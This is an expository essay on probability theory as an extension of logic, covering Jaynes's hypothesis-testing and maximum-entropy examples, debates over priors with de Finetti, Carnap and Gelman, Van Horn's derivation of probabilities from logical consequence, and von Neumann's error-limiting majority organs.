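Five bad parts in a row bring the evidence to +5 decibels, a probability of about 0.76 that the box is bad, but five among twelve bring it only to −2 decibels, or about 0.4. If roughly a quarter of the parts are bad, the tests favour neither hypothesis. When to stop testing depends on the consequences of a wrong decision, so the calculation alone cannot settle it. One rule Jaynes gives as an example is to reject the box once the evidence exceeds 0 decibels and accept it once the evidence falls to −13, where the probability that the box is good is at least 95%.

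Testing one part in the box gives us information about the others, even though the parts do not influence one another. Before any test, the probability of a bad part is 0.182. After one bad part it is 0.194, because the box is now more likely to be the worst one. Once we know which machine made the box, we can learn nothing more about later parts from earlier ones. Independence in this sense depends on what the reasoner knows, and Jaynes warned against confusing it with the absence of physical influence. He used the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistakes like this, in which people confuse knowledge with reality.

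### How a very improbable hypothesis can win

Suppose we test fifty parts and all fifty are bad. The formula gives +140 decibels for A, so the probability that A is false is about one in 10¹⁴. Nobody would believe this, since a machine that makes one bad part in three would almost never produce fifty in a row. Jaynes compared the robot to a small child who believes whatever it hears. The robot reached this conclusion because we told it that there were only two possibilities.

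He therefore added a third hypothesis, C, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the parts are bad. C has a prior probability of one in a million, or −60 decibels, and the priors of A and B hardly change. If every part tested is bad, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Bad parts in a row | A (1/3 bad) | B (1/6 bad) | C (99% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
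| 7 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |

The probability of A rises until the seventh part and then falls, even though every part tested is bad. At first the main alternative to A is B, under which bad parts are less probable. Once C has become more probable than B, each further bad part lowers the probability of A, because a bad part is almost certain under C. So with three hypotheses, a bad part no longer changes the evidence for A by a fixed number of decibels, since the change is +3 relative to B and −4.7 relative to C.

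Jaynes compared C to a fire extinguisher, which has no effect until it is needed. Including C does not make the robot sceptical about everything, because a single good part lowers the evidence for C relative to A by 18 decibels, nearly as much as four bad parts raise it. In the long run, C becomes more probable than A only if more than about 79% of the parts are bad.

### Estimating a fraction

We can have a hypothesis for every possible fraction f of bad parts, instead of only two or three. If f is the true fraction, the probability of a particular sequence with n bad parts among N is fⁿ(1 − f)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. To apply Bayes's rule as before, we multiply this by the prior for each f and rescale so that the total is 1. With a prior that is uniform from 0 to 1, the result peaks at n/N, the observed fraction. For large samples it is close to a bell curve with standard deviation √[(n/N)(1 − n/N)/N]. With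 25 bad parts among 100, for example, f has about a 90% probability of being between 0.18 and 0.32. With 100 among 400, the interval is half as wide.

On this reading, f is a fixed number that we don't know. The curve describes our information about it, and a better informed person would have a narrower curve for the same box. The factory problem is the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on 1/6, 1/3 and 99/100.

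The same data can therefore support very different conclusions when people reason correctly from different premises. After five bad parts in a row, someone with the uniform prior gives probability 6/7 to the next part being bad. Someone who knows about the eleven machines, and considers only A and B, gives a probability of 0.29.

### Where the first probabilities come from

The 1/11 came from the principle of indifference, which Jaynes derived from requirement 3c, that the same state of knowledge must lead to the same plausibilities. He considered a list of n propositions, exactly one of which is true, and swapped the labels of the first two. The proposition that was second is now first, and its probability is unchanged. If the information does not distinguish between the two propositions, the relabelled problem is the same as the original, so the first proposition on the new list must have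 the same probability as the first on the old one. The first two propositions on the original list are therefore equally probable. The same argument applies to every other pair, so each proposition has probability 1/n.

This works only if the information is symmetrical. For cases where we know something that favours some propositions over others, Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with what we know. The entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the possibilities. It is greatest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one of them is 1, so the method spreads the probability as evenly as the information allows.

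Jaynes's best-known example is from lectures he gave at Brandeis University in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces its wording. Someone has thrown a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give about 3.5. What probability should we assign to each face on the next throw?

Jaynes required the probabilities to have an average of 4.5 as well. Now take a tiny amount of probability from face 2 and give half of it to face 1 and half to face 3. Neither the total nor the average changes. If the entropy is already at its maximum, so small a shift cannot change it to first order, and this requires p₁p₃ = p₂². The same is true of any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is the previous one multiplied by a constant. For the average to be 4.5 the constant must be about 1.449, which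 gives:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Not everyone accepts this answer. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, solved the problem with Bayes's rule and got results radically different from the maximum-entropy ones. An objection in *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* explains how that can happen. The average is a fact about past throws, so one could start with a prior over sequences of throws and update it by Bayes's rule. If all sequences are equally probable initially, each face still has probability 1/6 on the next throw, whatever the average was. Other priors give other answers, and the expected value of the next throw need not be exactly 4.5.

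The objection seems right about the die. Jaynes's solution goes from "past throws averaged 4.5" to "the expected value of the next throw is 4.5", which does not follow. Maximum entropy is easier to defend when the expected value itself is the premise, because then there are no data to apply Bayes's rule to.

Jaynes (1968) also noted in *Prior Probabilities* that the method is limited to information precise enough to check against any proposed distribution. For example, if Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100, and we respect Jones's judgement, that reaction is evidence, but no known method converts it into a prior.

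Continuous quantities raise a further difficulty, because a prior that is uniform in f is not uniform in f². If f lies between 0 and 1, a prior uniform in f gives probability 1/2 to f being below 1/2, while a prior uniform in f² gives 1/4. Jaynes looked for changes that leave the state of knowledge as it was, and required the prior to stay the same under them. Suppose we know nothing about the scale of an unknown length. Our probabilities should then be the same in metres, feet or any other unit, so "between 1 and 2" must be as probable as "between 10 and 20". Only a prior density proportional to 1/length has this property. But its total over all positive lengths is infinite, so it is not strictly a probability distribution.

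### Infinite sets as limits of finite ones

Jaynes's general policy for such cases was to do all the arithmetic with a finite number of terms, and only then examine how the result behaves as that number grows. The prior for a length is thus acceptable as the limit of priors on finite ranges, provided the conclusions converge as the range expands. In his view, a continuous f is itself an approximation, because a machine makes only finitely many parts in its lifetime.

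*Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), another chapter of the book, shows what can go wrong otherwise. Its example is a point picked at random from a grid that is infinite from the start, where A is now the proposition that the point's column number is smaller than its row number. In every column, A is true at infinitely many points and false at finitely many, so A seems to have probability 1 whichever column the point is in. In every row, A is true at finitely many points and false at infinitely many, so A seems to have probability 0 whichever row the point is in. The overall probability of A should equal both its average over the columns and its average over the rows, so it would have to be both 1 and 0.

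No such conflict can arise on a finite grid. As the grid grows, the probability of A approaches a limit that depends on the ratio of columns to rows. The limit is 1/2 if there are as many columns as rows, 3/4 if there are half as many, and 1/4 if there are twice as many. The question has no answer on the infinite grid because the premises no longer include this ratio.

A second paradox, which Jaynes took from a 1986 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, comes from a change of premises halfway through the argument. Someone repeatedly throws a four-sided die whose faces form two pairs of opposites, and records the results. Whenever two opposites appear next to each other in the record, both are erased. We see only the final record and have to say whether the last throw caused an erasure. Given the record before that throw, at most one of the four faces could cause one, so the probability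 is at most 1/4. But if we start from the final record and it is not empty, four records could have come just before it, and in three of those cases the last throw caused an erasure, so the probability seems to be at least 3/4.

The first argument treats all sequences of throws as equally probable, and the second treats all earlier records as equally probable. These assumptions are very different because, after 40 throws, a record with 20 symbols can come from about 10¹⁴ different sequences, while a record with 40 symbols can come from only one. Jaynes blamed the notation, which did not show the background information and so hid that it had changed.

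The standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, also prevent the grid paradox. They require the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities to add up in the same way as finitely many, and no uniform distribution over an infinite grid can satisfy this rule. Jaynes was surprised that he agreed with Kolmogorov on nearly all technical questions. He disagreed strongly with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who did not apply this rule to infinitely many possibilities and accepted cases like the grid as genuine.

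### De Finetti's alternative

De Finetti also rejected the idea that information determines a prior. For him a probability is a person's degree of belief, measured by the odds at which that person would bet on either side. The only requirement is coherence, which means that the person must not accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. For example, someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't will spend 1.20 and get back 1 either way. Avoiding such losses requires people to follow the rules of probability, but it doesn't determine their priors.

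In the factory, one person may start with a probability of 1/11 for A and another with 1/2. If both consider only A and B, their probabilities for A rise to 0.76 and 0.97 after five bad parts in a row, and to 0.990 and 0.999 after ten. Shared evidence often brings people's probabilities closer together like this. But if someone gives a hypothesis probability zero, Bayes's rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence.

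Jaynes replied that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior, and that personal probability belongs to psychology. An engineer's opinion that a machine is reliable deserves respect, but a statistical analysis should use the stress calculations and rates of wear on which that opinion is based. For Jaynes, a probability is subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, but it is also objective in the sense that it does not depend on who has that knowledge.

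It is hard to object to this as an ideal, but the ideal does not produce the number. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* itself acknowledges that there is "no single universal rule for assigning priors". It lists four principles, among them maximum entropy, and expects that people will discover more. Where none of them applies, two people can satisfy all of Jaynes's requirements, as far as anyone can check, and still start from different priors. De Finetti's account fits that situation better. (A third option is to leave the prior open and calculate the range of possible conclusions.)

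The two men were also extending different parts of logic. Coherence resembles consistency, which limits which beliefs can be held together but doesn't determine which to hold. Jaynes wanted something closer to logical consequence, with the premises determining how credible the conclusion is. He achieved this only when the premises include a prior or are enough to determine one.

### Checking a model

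The rules do not supply the hypotheses either. Jaynes (1990) called conceiving the right hypothesis the highest form of creativity, "far transcending mere mathematical skill". Deductive logic also relies on premises it doesn't supply, but adding a premise never overturns a deduction. By contrast, the robot was practically certain of A after fifty bad parts when C was not among its hypotheses, and adding C would have reversed that conclusion.

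Gelman and Shalizi (2010) built a general objection on this point in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They argued that every model used in social science is false, and that enough data will show this. Yet a reasoner who only updates by Bayes's rule treats it as certain that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true. When none is, the probability tends to concentrate on whichever comes closest to predicting the data, and that hypothesis may still be badly wrong about what we want to know.

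In the factory example, suppose that a quarter of the parts in the box are bad, but the robot considers only two possible fractions, 1/3 (hypothesis A) and 1/6. If 300 parts out of 1,200 turn out bad, the evidence for A reaches about +21 decibels, a probability above 99%. But A predicts about 400 bad parts, give or take 16, so the result is six standard deviations too low. Comparing the data with this prediction reveals a problem that the probability of A doesn't show.

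Gelman and Shalizi recommended checks of this kind, in which researchers fit a model, use it to simulate new data sets, and see whether the real data look like the simulated ones. In their example, from their own research on income and voting in the United States, the first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model did not fit, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did all this without calculating the probability that either model was true.

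They treat the prior as one more assumption to test, so they don't need the uniquely correct priors that Jaynes looked for. They still counted him as an ally because he had shown how much one can learn when a model fails. Jaynes wrote that a mismatch between prediction and observation is a clue to a better hypothesis. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of responses to a book on the philosophy of statistics, Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is still underdeveloped.

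A follower of Jaynes can reply that the check is Bayesian inference with an unstated hypothesis. If we add the hypothesis that a quarter of the parts are bad, with a prior of one in a million, then after the same 1,200 parts it is about 4,000 times as probable as A. Any particular sequence of 1,200 results is also extremely improbable under all of these hypotheses. We find the number of bad parts suspicious, rather than some other feature of the sequence, because we already have other fractions in mind.

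This works well once someone has thought of the new hypothesis, but it does not explain how to notice that one is needed. Adding "none of the above" to the list does not help much, since Bayes's rule then needs the probability of the data if every listed hypothesis is false, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Gelman and Shalizi pointed out that physicists knew Newtonian physics was in serious trouble before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. They seem to be right about this. Choosing what to check requires some idea of what might be wrong, but it does not require a hypothesis with a prior and definite predictions.

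It is less clear whether this counts against probability as logic. Gelman and Shalizi themselves described Bayesian inference as deductive, because it works out what follows from the data and a model's assumptions. When a valid argument leads to a false conclusion, we can deduce that at least one premise is false, but not which one or what to put in its place. With probability we can't deduce even that much, because a result six standard deviations from the prediction does not contradict A. We have to judge when a result is improbable enough to make us doubt the premises.

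## Van Horn's derivation of probability from the properties of logical consequence

Jaynes wanted the premises to determine how credible a conclusion is, but the sum and product rules do not determine the prior. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, proved that in propositional logic the premise alone determines every probability if degrees of plausibility preserve four properties of logical consequence. The probability of A given X is then the fraction of the truth assignments making X true that also make A true.

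Van Horn's approach is the most literal way of extending deductive logic. The relation of logical consequence is the same for every subject, and whether X ⊨ A holds depends only on X and A. Van Horn required the same of A|X, the plausibility of A given X. He compared it to a computer program that receives the two formulas as text and has no other information about the problem, including what the letters stand for. Any fact we want the program to take into account has to be written into X, even the fact that a die cannot land on two faces at once. Van Horn asked what follows if all background knowledge fits into a propositional formula, without trying to settle whether it does.

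### Four properties of consequence

Van Horn's requirements apply to any premise X that is true in at least one case:

- Equivalence: if X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent given X, then A|X = B|Y.
- Definition: if the symbol s does not occur in A, X or E, then adding "s if and only if E" to X leaves A|X unchanged.
- Irrelevance: if Y is not contradictory and has no symbols in common with A or X, then adding Y to X leaves A|X unchanged.
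- Strictness: if X makes A imply B but does not make B imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B given X.

The first three hold for logical consequence. For instance, introducing an abbreviation never lets mathematicians prove anything new that doesn't mention the abbreviation.

Strictness comes from an ordering that deductive logic already contains. Suppose we know only that exactly one of s₁, s₂ and s₃ is true. Then "s₁ or s₂" is true whenever s₁ is true, and also when s₂ is true, so it should be more plausible than s₁. Van Horn pointed out that the other three requirements allow a crude function that returns "true" if X implies A, "false" if X implies "not A", and "unknown" otherwise. This function violates strictness because a premise can arrange any number of propositions in a chain, each implying the next but not the reverse. Each proposition then needs a different value, and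 the function has only three.

One reader of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's informal summary of the result, called strictness a pretty strong assumption because it gives every logically possible case a probability above zero. The reply was that plausibilities describe the information someone has, and a premise that doesn't rule out a case gives no reason to treat it as impossible. That seems right as long as the number of cases is finite.

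### Turning a premise into an urn

The proof reduces every problem to one about drawing a ball from an urn. One such problem is how plausible a is, given the premise "a or b".

1. Three truth assignments make the premise true. Introduce a new symbol for each of them by adding three definitions: t₁ if and only if a and b, t₂ if and only if a and not b, t₃ if and only if b and not a. By the definition requirement, the plausibility of a does not change.
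2. Given the enlarged premise, a is equivalent to "t₁ or t₂". By the equivalence requirement, we can ask about "t₁ or t₂" instead.
3. The enlarged premise is equivalent to a different list of statements: exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true; a if and only if t₁ or t₂; b if and only if t₁ or t₃. The last two statements now define a and b in terms of the new symbols.
4. Since a and b no longer occur anywhere else, the definition requirement lets us delete their definitions.

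We are left with the plausibility of "t₁ or t₂", given that exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true. This is like the plausibility that a ball drawn from an urn of three numbered balls is one of the first two. The same steps show that, for any A and X, if n truth assignments make X true and m of those make A true, then A|X equals the plausibility that a ball drawn from an urn of n numbered balls is one of the first m.

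It follows that the choice of vocabulary doesn't affect plausibilities, provided that the possible cases match. Suppose a quantity x has ten possible values. One person uses symbols for statements like "x equals the third value", and another for statements like "x is at most the third value". The two vocabularies can express the same things. If each person's premise states how their symbols are related, both vocabularies have ten possible cases, and the two people get the same plausibilities. Van Horn called this invariance under a change of variables. Renaming symbols is a special case, and so is exchanging a symbol with its negation. Therefore, if X treats s and "not s" alike, they are equally plausible.

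The irrelevance requirement reduces the two numbers m and n to their ratio. If we add the premise that exactly one of five unrelated symbols is true, both counts become five times as large, but the plausibility must stay the same. So 2 cases out of 3 are worth as much as 10 out of 15. To compare two different ratios, write them with the same denominator, say 8/12 and 9/12. In an urn of twelve, "one of the first eight" implies "one of the first nine" but not the reverse, so by strictness the larger ratio has the larger plausibility. The plausibilities are therefore in the same order as the fractions from 0 to 1, and we can use the fractions to represent them:

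```
           number of truth assignments that make both A and X true
P(A|X)  =  -------------------------------------------------------
               number of truth assignments that make X true
```

Given only "a or b", the probability of a is 2/3. The usual rules follow by counting. If n truth assignments make X true, p of those make B true, and m of those p also make A true, then m/n = (p/n) × (m/p), which is the product rule. Van Horn also checked that this ratio satisfies all four requirements, which shows that they are compatible with one another.

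The requirements determine only which plausibilities are equal and which are greater, so the square of the ratio would also satisfy them, just as Jaynes's robot could store any increasing function of the probability. Only with the ratio itself do the sum and product rules take their standard form.

This formula is close to Laplace's definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones. Laplace added the condition that nothing should lead us to expect one case rather than another, which arguably makes the definition circular. Van Horn's theorem doesn't need the condition, because a case is a truth assignment that makes the premise true. But the premise must contain everything we know, as a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand illustrates. One box has a gold coin in each of its two drawers, another has two silver coins, and the third has one of each. The boxes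 stand in a row in an unknown order. We open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. How probable is it that the other drawer also contains gold?

If we consider only the second box, its other drawer contains either gold or silver, which suggests 1/2. Counting the contents of all six drawers gives a different answer:

| Second box | Possible contents of the other two boxes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
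| Gold, gold | Two silver coins in one and one of each in the other; two orders of the boxes, two orders of the mixed coins | 4 |
| Gold, silver | Two gold coins in one and two silver in the other; two orders of the boxes | 2 |

The probability is 4/6, or 2/3, which is also what Bayes's rule gives. Equal cases lead to unequal probabilities in this example because one description of the second box covers twice as many cases as the other.

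### Fewer assumptions than Cox

Cox's theorem, on which Jaynes relied, begins with assumptions about how plausibilities combine. Van Horn needed none of these:

| | Cox's theorem, as Van Horn summarizes it | Van Horn's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibilities | Real numbers | Any values with a partial order |
| "not A" | Its plausibility depends only on that of A | Derived |
| "A and B" | A continuous, strictly increasing function F | Derived |
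| Supply of problems | Plausibilities come arbitrarily close to any three numbers | Unlimited supply of symbols |
| Result | Rules for combining probabilities | The rules and the probabilities |

Halpern had pointed out that using real numbers is a strong assumption, because it means that any two beliefs are comparable. Van Horn did not assume that any two plausibilities are comparable, but proved it. Halpern's example of twelve cases does not affect this theorem, because Van Horn allowed only one plausibility function for all problems.

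Van Horn took the idea of the urn from a recent paper by Clayton and Waddington, who wanted to "bridge the intuition gap" in Cox's theorem. They replaced its less intuitive assumptions with others and proved, rather than assumed, that F is strictly increasing and that there are enough different plausibilities. Van Horn remarked that by then most of the proof was complete and there was no need to solve the equations for F and S. They also turned Jaynes's principle of indifference into the precise rule that consistently renaming the symbols in A and X leaves the plausibility unchanged. From this rule they derived the ratio of favourable to possible cases, but only for urns.

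Their list has eleven assumptions. Van Horn kept close variants of the ones about logical equivalence and strict implication, and replaced the renaming rule with the definition and irrelevance requirements, which are stronger. These requirements made most of the other assumptions unnecessary and extended the result from urns to every propositional premise.

Van Horn argued that these requirements are harder to dispute than Cox's because each preserves a property of deduction. But each must also be reasonable for uncertain conclusions, because plausible reasoning can't keep every property of deduction. At the least, it has to give up the rule that extra premises never invalidate a conclusion.

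The definition requirement deserves the most scrutiny because it forces all cases to have equal weight. Suppose every symbol is true with probability 0.7, independently of the others. This assignment satisfies equivalence, irrelevance and strictness. Adding the definition "s if and only if b" leaves the case where both are true, with weight 0.49, and the case where both are false, with weight 0.09, so the probability of b rises from 0.7 to about 0.84. The definition has acted as evidence about b, which would be absurd for a program that attaches no meaning to s. But if s already meant "the alarm is ringing" and b "there is a burglar", then "s if and only if b" would be real information and should change the probability of b. The main question is therefore whether plausibility is purely formal, since the requirement is right if it is.

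A critic commenting on *Probability theory does not extend logic* objected, as Shafer had, to measuring credibility by a single number, and used intuitionistic logic to support the objection. Van Horn replied that the newer theorem derives the single number from properties of classical logic. His reply answers anyone who accepts those properties, but not an intuitionist, because the theorem doesn't apply to intuitionistic logic. It also doesn't provide the distinction Shafer wanted between having no evidence and having balanced evidence.

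### Two successes and a third trial

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ mean that the first, second and third trials of an experiment succeed, and suppose we know only that the first two succeeded. Two truth assignments agree with the premise "s₁ and s₂", and s₃ is true in one of them, so the probability of a third success is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a million successes. The irrelevance requirement also implies that the earlier successes make no difference, because the premise has no symbols in common with s₃.

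Carnap knew this function and rejected it. He called a truth assignment a "state description", and Wittgenstein had already defined probability by counting such cases in his *Tractatus*. Carnap objected that weighting them all equally amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Instead he proposed a function called c*. For repeated trials, it makes every possible number of successes equally probable and then divides that probability equally among the sequences with that number of successes. For three trials, the two functions give these probabilities:

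| Number of successes | Number of sequences | Each sequence, equal weights | Each sequence, c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Under c*, three successes in a row have probability 1/4, and two successes followed by a failure have probability 1/12. After two successes, the probability of a third success is therefore 3/4.

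This agrees with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (n + 1)/(n + 2). As Franklin (2001) recounts in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, even Keynes ridiculed the rule for its results in small samples. It gives the next sunrise a probability of 1/2 before any observation and 2/3 after one. Franklin replied that people sometimes have to decide on so little evidence. In a case from the Talmud, a woman's first two sons have died after circumcision. One rabbi rules that she must not circumcise the third, while another would allow the third but not a fourth. Both assume that one should learn from experience, though they disagree about how quickly.

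Carnap did not claim that c* was the only adequate function, and later proposed a family of functions with a parameter λ. For trials with two possible outcomes, the probability of another success after s successes in n trials is (s + λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives c*, and a probability of 3/4 after two successes in a row. With λ = 10, the same two successes raise the probability only to about 0.58, and the probability approaches 1/2 as λ grows without limit. Logic does not seem to determine which value of λ to use.

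Van Horn thought Carnap had left something out of the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* likens Carnap's measures to a person's degrees of belief before the person has learned anything. On that view, the initial measure has to include a readiness to learn. Van Horn held that we expect the third trial to resemble the first two because we believe the trials have something in common, such as an unknown success rate. He thought this belief belongs in X.

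He showed how to write it as a propositional formula. A small version has three possible success rates, 0, 1/2 and 1, exactly one of which is correct. Each trial is also in one of two hidden states. At rate 0 neither state produces a success, at rate 1/2 one of them does, and at rate 1 both do. With three trials there are 3 × 2³ = 24 cases:

| Success rate | All cases | First two trials succeed | All three succeed |
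|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 9 |

After two successes, the probability of a third is 9/10. It is about 0.79 with eleven equally spaced rates and ten hidden states, and about 0.754 with 101 rates and 100 states. As the number of rates grows, the probability approaches 3/4, the value given by c*. The irrelevance requirement still holds because the premise now connects the three trials.

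So equal weights do not prevent learning, and Van Horn's answer to Carnap's objection succeeds. But the formula for X depends on how we choose to space the possible rates. If we space their squares equally, the probability of a third success approaches 4/5 instead of 3/4. Van Horn showed that one can approximate any continuous distribution of rates in a similar way. We also introduce the hidden states to get the numbers we want, and usually nobody has observed them or has any other reason to believe in them. So although the theorem derives the prior from the premise, in cases like this we choose the premise to get the prior we want.

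Van Horn, following Jaynes, accepted that different background information leads to different rules for learning, and that there is no general rule. Franklin likewise argued that differences in background information can usually explain disagreements about priors. Carnap had hoped instead that the meanings of the words would determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

### How the premise divides the cases

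If all we know is that a ball is red or blue, but not both, the probability of red is 1/2. If all we know is that it is light red, dark red or blue, the probability of red is 2/3. According to Franklin, examples like this did more than anything else to discredit the idea that logic determines probabilities.

Van Horn's reply to Shafer's example of life around Sirius applies here too. The two premises express different information, because the second rules out light blue balls, which is evidence against blue.

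This makes the system consistent, but it allows a premise that is true only because of what a word means to change a probability. Suppose the premise is empty, so that "the ball is red" has probability 1/2. Now add the premise that if the ball is crimson, it is red. This follows from the meaning of "crimson" and gives no information about this ball. Yet it excludes the case "crimson and not red", which raises the probability of red to 2/3. The definition requirement does not prevent this, because it covers only new symbols whose truth the old ones determine completely, and a red ball may or may not be crimson.

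Carnap kept such facts out of the evidence, which he reserved for reports of observations. For properties of which exactly one must hold, like the faces of a die, he changed the definition of a state description. Van Horn put meanings and observations into the same premise, where both affect the count. But a richer vocabulary for shades of red does not seem like a reason to expect a red ball. Someone could add premises to restore the balance, but would first have to know what the balance should be.

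The theorem is more convincing when the problem determines the cases. In Franklin's example, we know only that a man called Tex is a Texan and that 90% of Texans are rich. It seems natural to give "Tex is rich" a probability of 0.9. Franklin argued that only those who believe in logical probability can justify this, because de Finetti's coherence, for instance, permits any other value too. Van Horn's formula gives 0.9. If there are ten Texans and exactly nine are rich, there are ten cases, one for each person who could be the exception, and Tex is rich in nine of them.

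Franklin also thought that defenders of logical probability had promised too much. They do not need a single correct prior for every problem, as long as logical considerations show that some priors are better than others. This position is more modest than Van Horn's and easier to defend against the crimson ball example.

### Infinite domains

The theorem covers only formulas with finitely many symbols, so Van Horn adopted Jaynes's policy of treating infinite problems as limits of finite ones. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, we know that y is less than x², and we want the probability that y is also less than (1 − x)². We can divide both ranges into n equal intervals, with a symbol for each, and count the pairs of intervals that satisfy these conditions. With ten intervals, Van Horn's way of counting gives 4 pairs out of 34, or 0.12. With thirty, it gives 63 out of 303, or 0.21. The limit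 is 1/4, the ratio of the two areas.

Van Horn represented a number between 0 and 1 by its binary digits, with one symbol for each digit. Truth assignments to the first ten symbols divide the range into 1,024 equal intervals, and equal weights on the assignments give the uniform distribution. Van Horn proved that a suitable sequence of formulas exists for every premise with a positive probability under this distribution. One can then calculate the limit with ordinary integrals instead of constructing the sequence each time.

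The choice of what to divide into intervals also matters here, since a distribution uniform in the side length of a square is not uniform in its area. The change-of-variables result does not remove this difficulty, because equal intervals of length do not correspond to equal intervals of area.

Strictness also fails in the limit, where "x is exactly 1/2" and a contradiction both have probability 0, although only the first is possible. Van Horn acknowledged that the treatment of infinite domains was incomplete. It does not cover quantities without an upper or lower bound, or an endless series of trials with a common success rate, where the probability of the premise shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows. Van Horn expected to resolve such problems with other measures and other ways of encoding numbers, but each would be a further choice that the four requirements do not determine.

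## Von Neumann's logic of unreliable components

Jaynes's robot reasons about uncertain propositions, but its calculations never go wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the opposite case, in which the propositions are definitely true or false but the relays, vacuum tubes or nerve cells that carry out the logic can malfunction.

In his 1948 address *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann argued that computing machines needed a different kind of formal logic. Logicians ask only whether one can reach a conclusion in a finite number of steps, however many. In a machine the number of steps matters, because each step takes time and may go wrong. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might perform 10¹² operations on a typical problem, so the probability of failure in each had to be well below 10⁻¹². Engineers of the time considered a telephone relay excellent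 if it failed about once in 10⁹ operations.

Von Neumann wanted a logic that would count the steps in a chain of reasoning and give every operation a small probability of failure. He expected it to rely less on combinatorics and more on analysis (the mathematics of continuous quantities), and to move closer to thermodynamics. He also thought designers could learn from living things, which keep working while some of their parts fail, whereas engineers stopped a computer at the first error and searched for the faulty part.

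### Logical formulas as machines

Von Neumann's lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), treat error as "an essential part of the process", as important to the design of a machine as its intended logical structure.

The simplest automaton in the lectures is a box with several input lines and one output line, each either active or inactive. A list of input combinations defines the box. If the active inputs match an entry on the list, the output becomes active after a fixed delay. The list is a truth table if we read "active" as "true". Von Neumann proved that three small components, which he called organs, are enough to build every such box if the delay can be long enough. The organs compute "a and b", "a or b" and "a and not b".

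A logical formula doesn't involve time, but any physical device that implements it takes time to operate. Von Neumann saw an advantage in this, because the delay prevents certain vicious circles. Suppose we connect the output of a "not" organ to its own input. As a formula, this would mean that x is true exactly when x is false, which is impossible. Because of the delay, the actual device alternates between active and inactive.

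Some types of organ are sufficient on their own to build any logical function. One is the NAND organ, which is active unless both of its inputs are active. Another is the majority organ, which has three inputs and agrees with at least two of them. If one input is permanently inactive, the majority organ computes "and" of the other two, and if one is permanently active, it computes "or". It cannot compute "not" directly, because activating more inputs never turns it off. Von Neumann therefore represented each proposition with two lines, exactly one of which is active, so that swapping the lines negates the proposition.

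### How a majority vote limits error

If every organ gives the wrong output with probability e, independently of everything else, errors accumulate in a long chain. For example, an organ can store one bit by repeatedly feeding its output back into its input. In each cycle, the difference between 1/2 and the probability that the bit is correct is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e = 0.01, the bit is correct with probability 0.68 after 50 cycles and 0.51 after 200. Von Neumann called such an output irrelevant rather than incorrect, since it no longer depends on what the organ was supposed to store.

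A majority organ can counteract this. Suppose its three inputs should all carry the same message, and each is independently wrong with probability h.

1. Exactly two inputs are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h), and all three with probability h³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³.
2. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. Writing M for 3h² − 2h³, we get (1 − e)M + e(1 − M), which equals e + (1 − 2e)M.

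The new error probability is therefore

```
h' = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)
```

We can use three outputs of this kind, from separate organs, as the inputs to another vote, and so on. Starting from h = 0.2, the error develops as follows:

| Number of votes | Error if e = 0.01 | Error if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.1119 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.0441 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.331 |
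| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.0103 | 0.372 |

To find where the error settles, set h' equal to h. One solution is always h = 1/2, and the others are

```
h = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))
```

For e = 0.01 the square root is about 0.9794, and the lower solution is 0.0103. Almost all the remaining error comes from the last organ, which fails with probability 0.01 however good its inputs are. If e is above 1/6, the expression under the root is negative, so 1/2 is the only solution and the error approaches 1/2.

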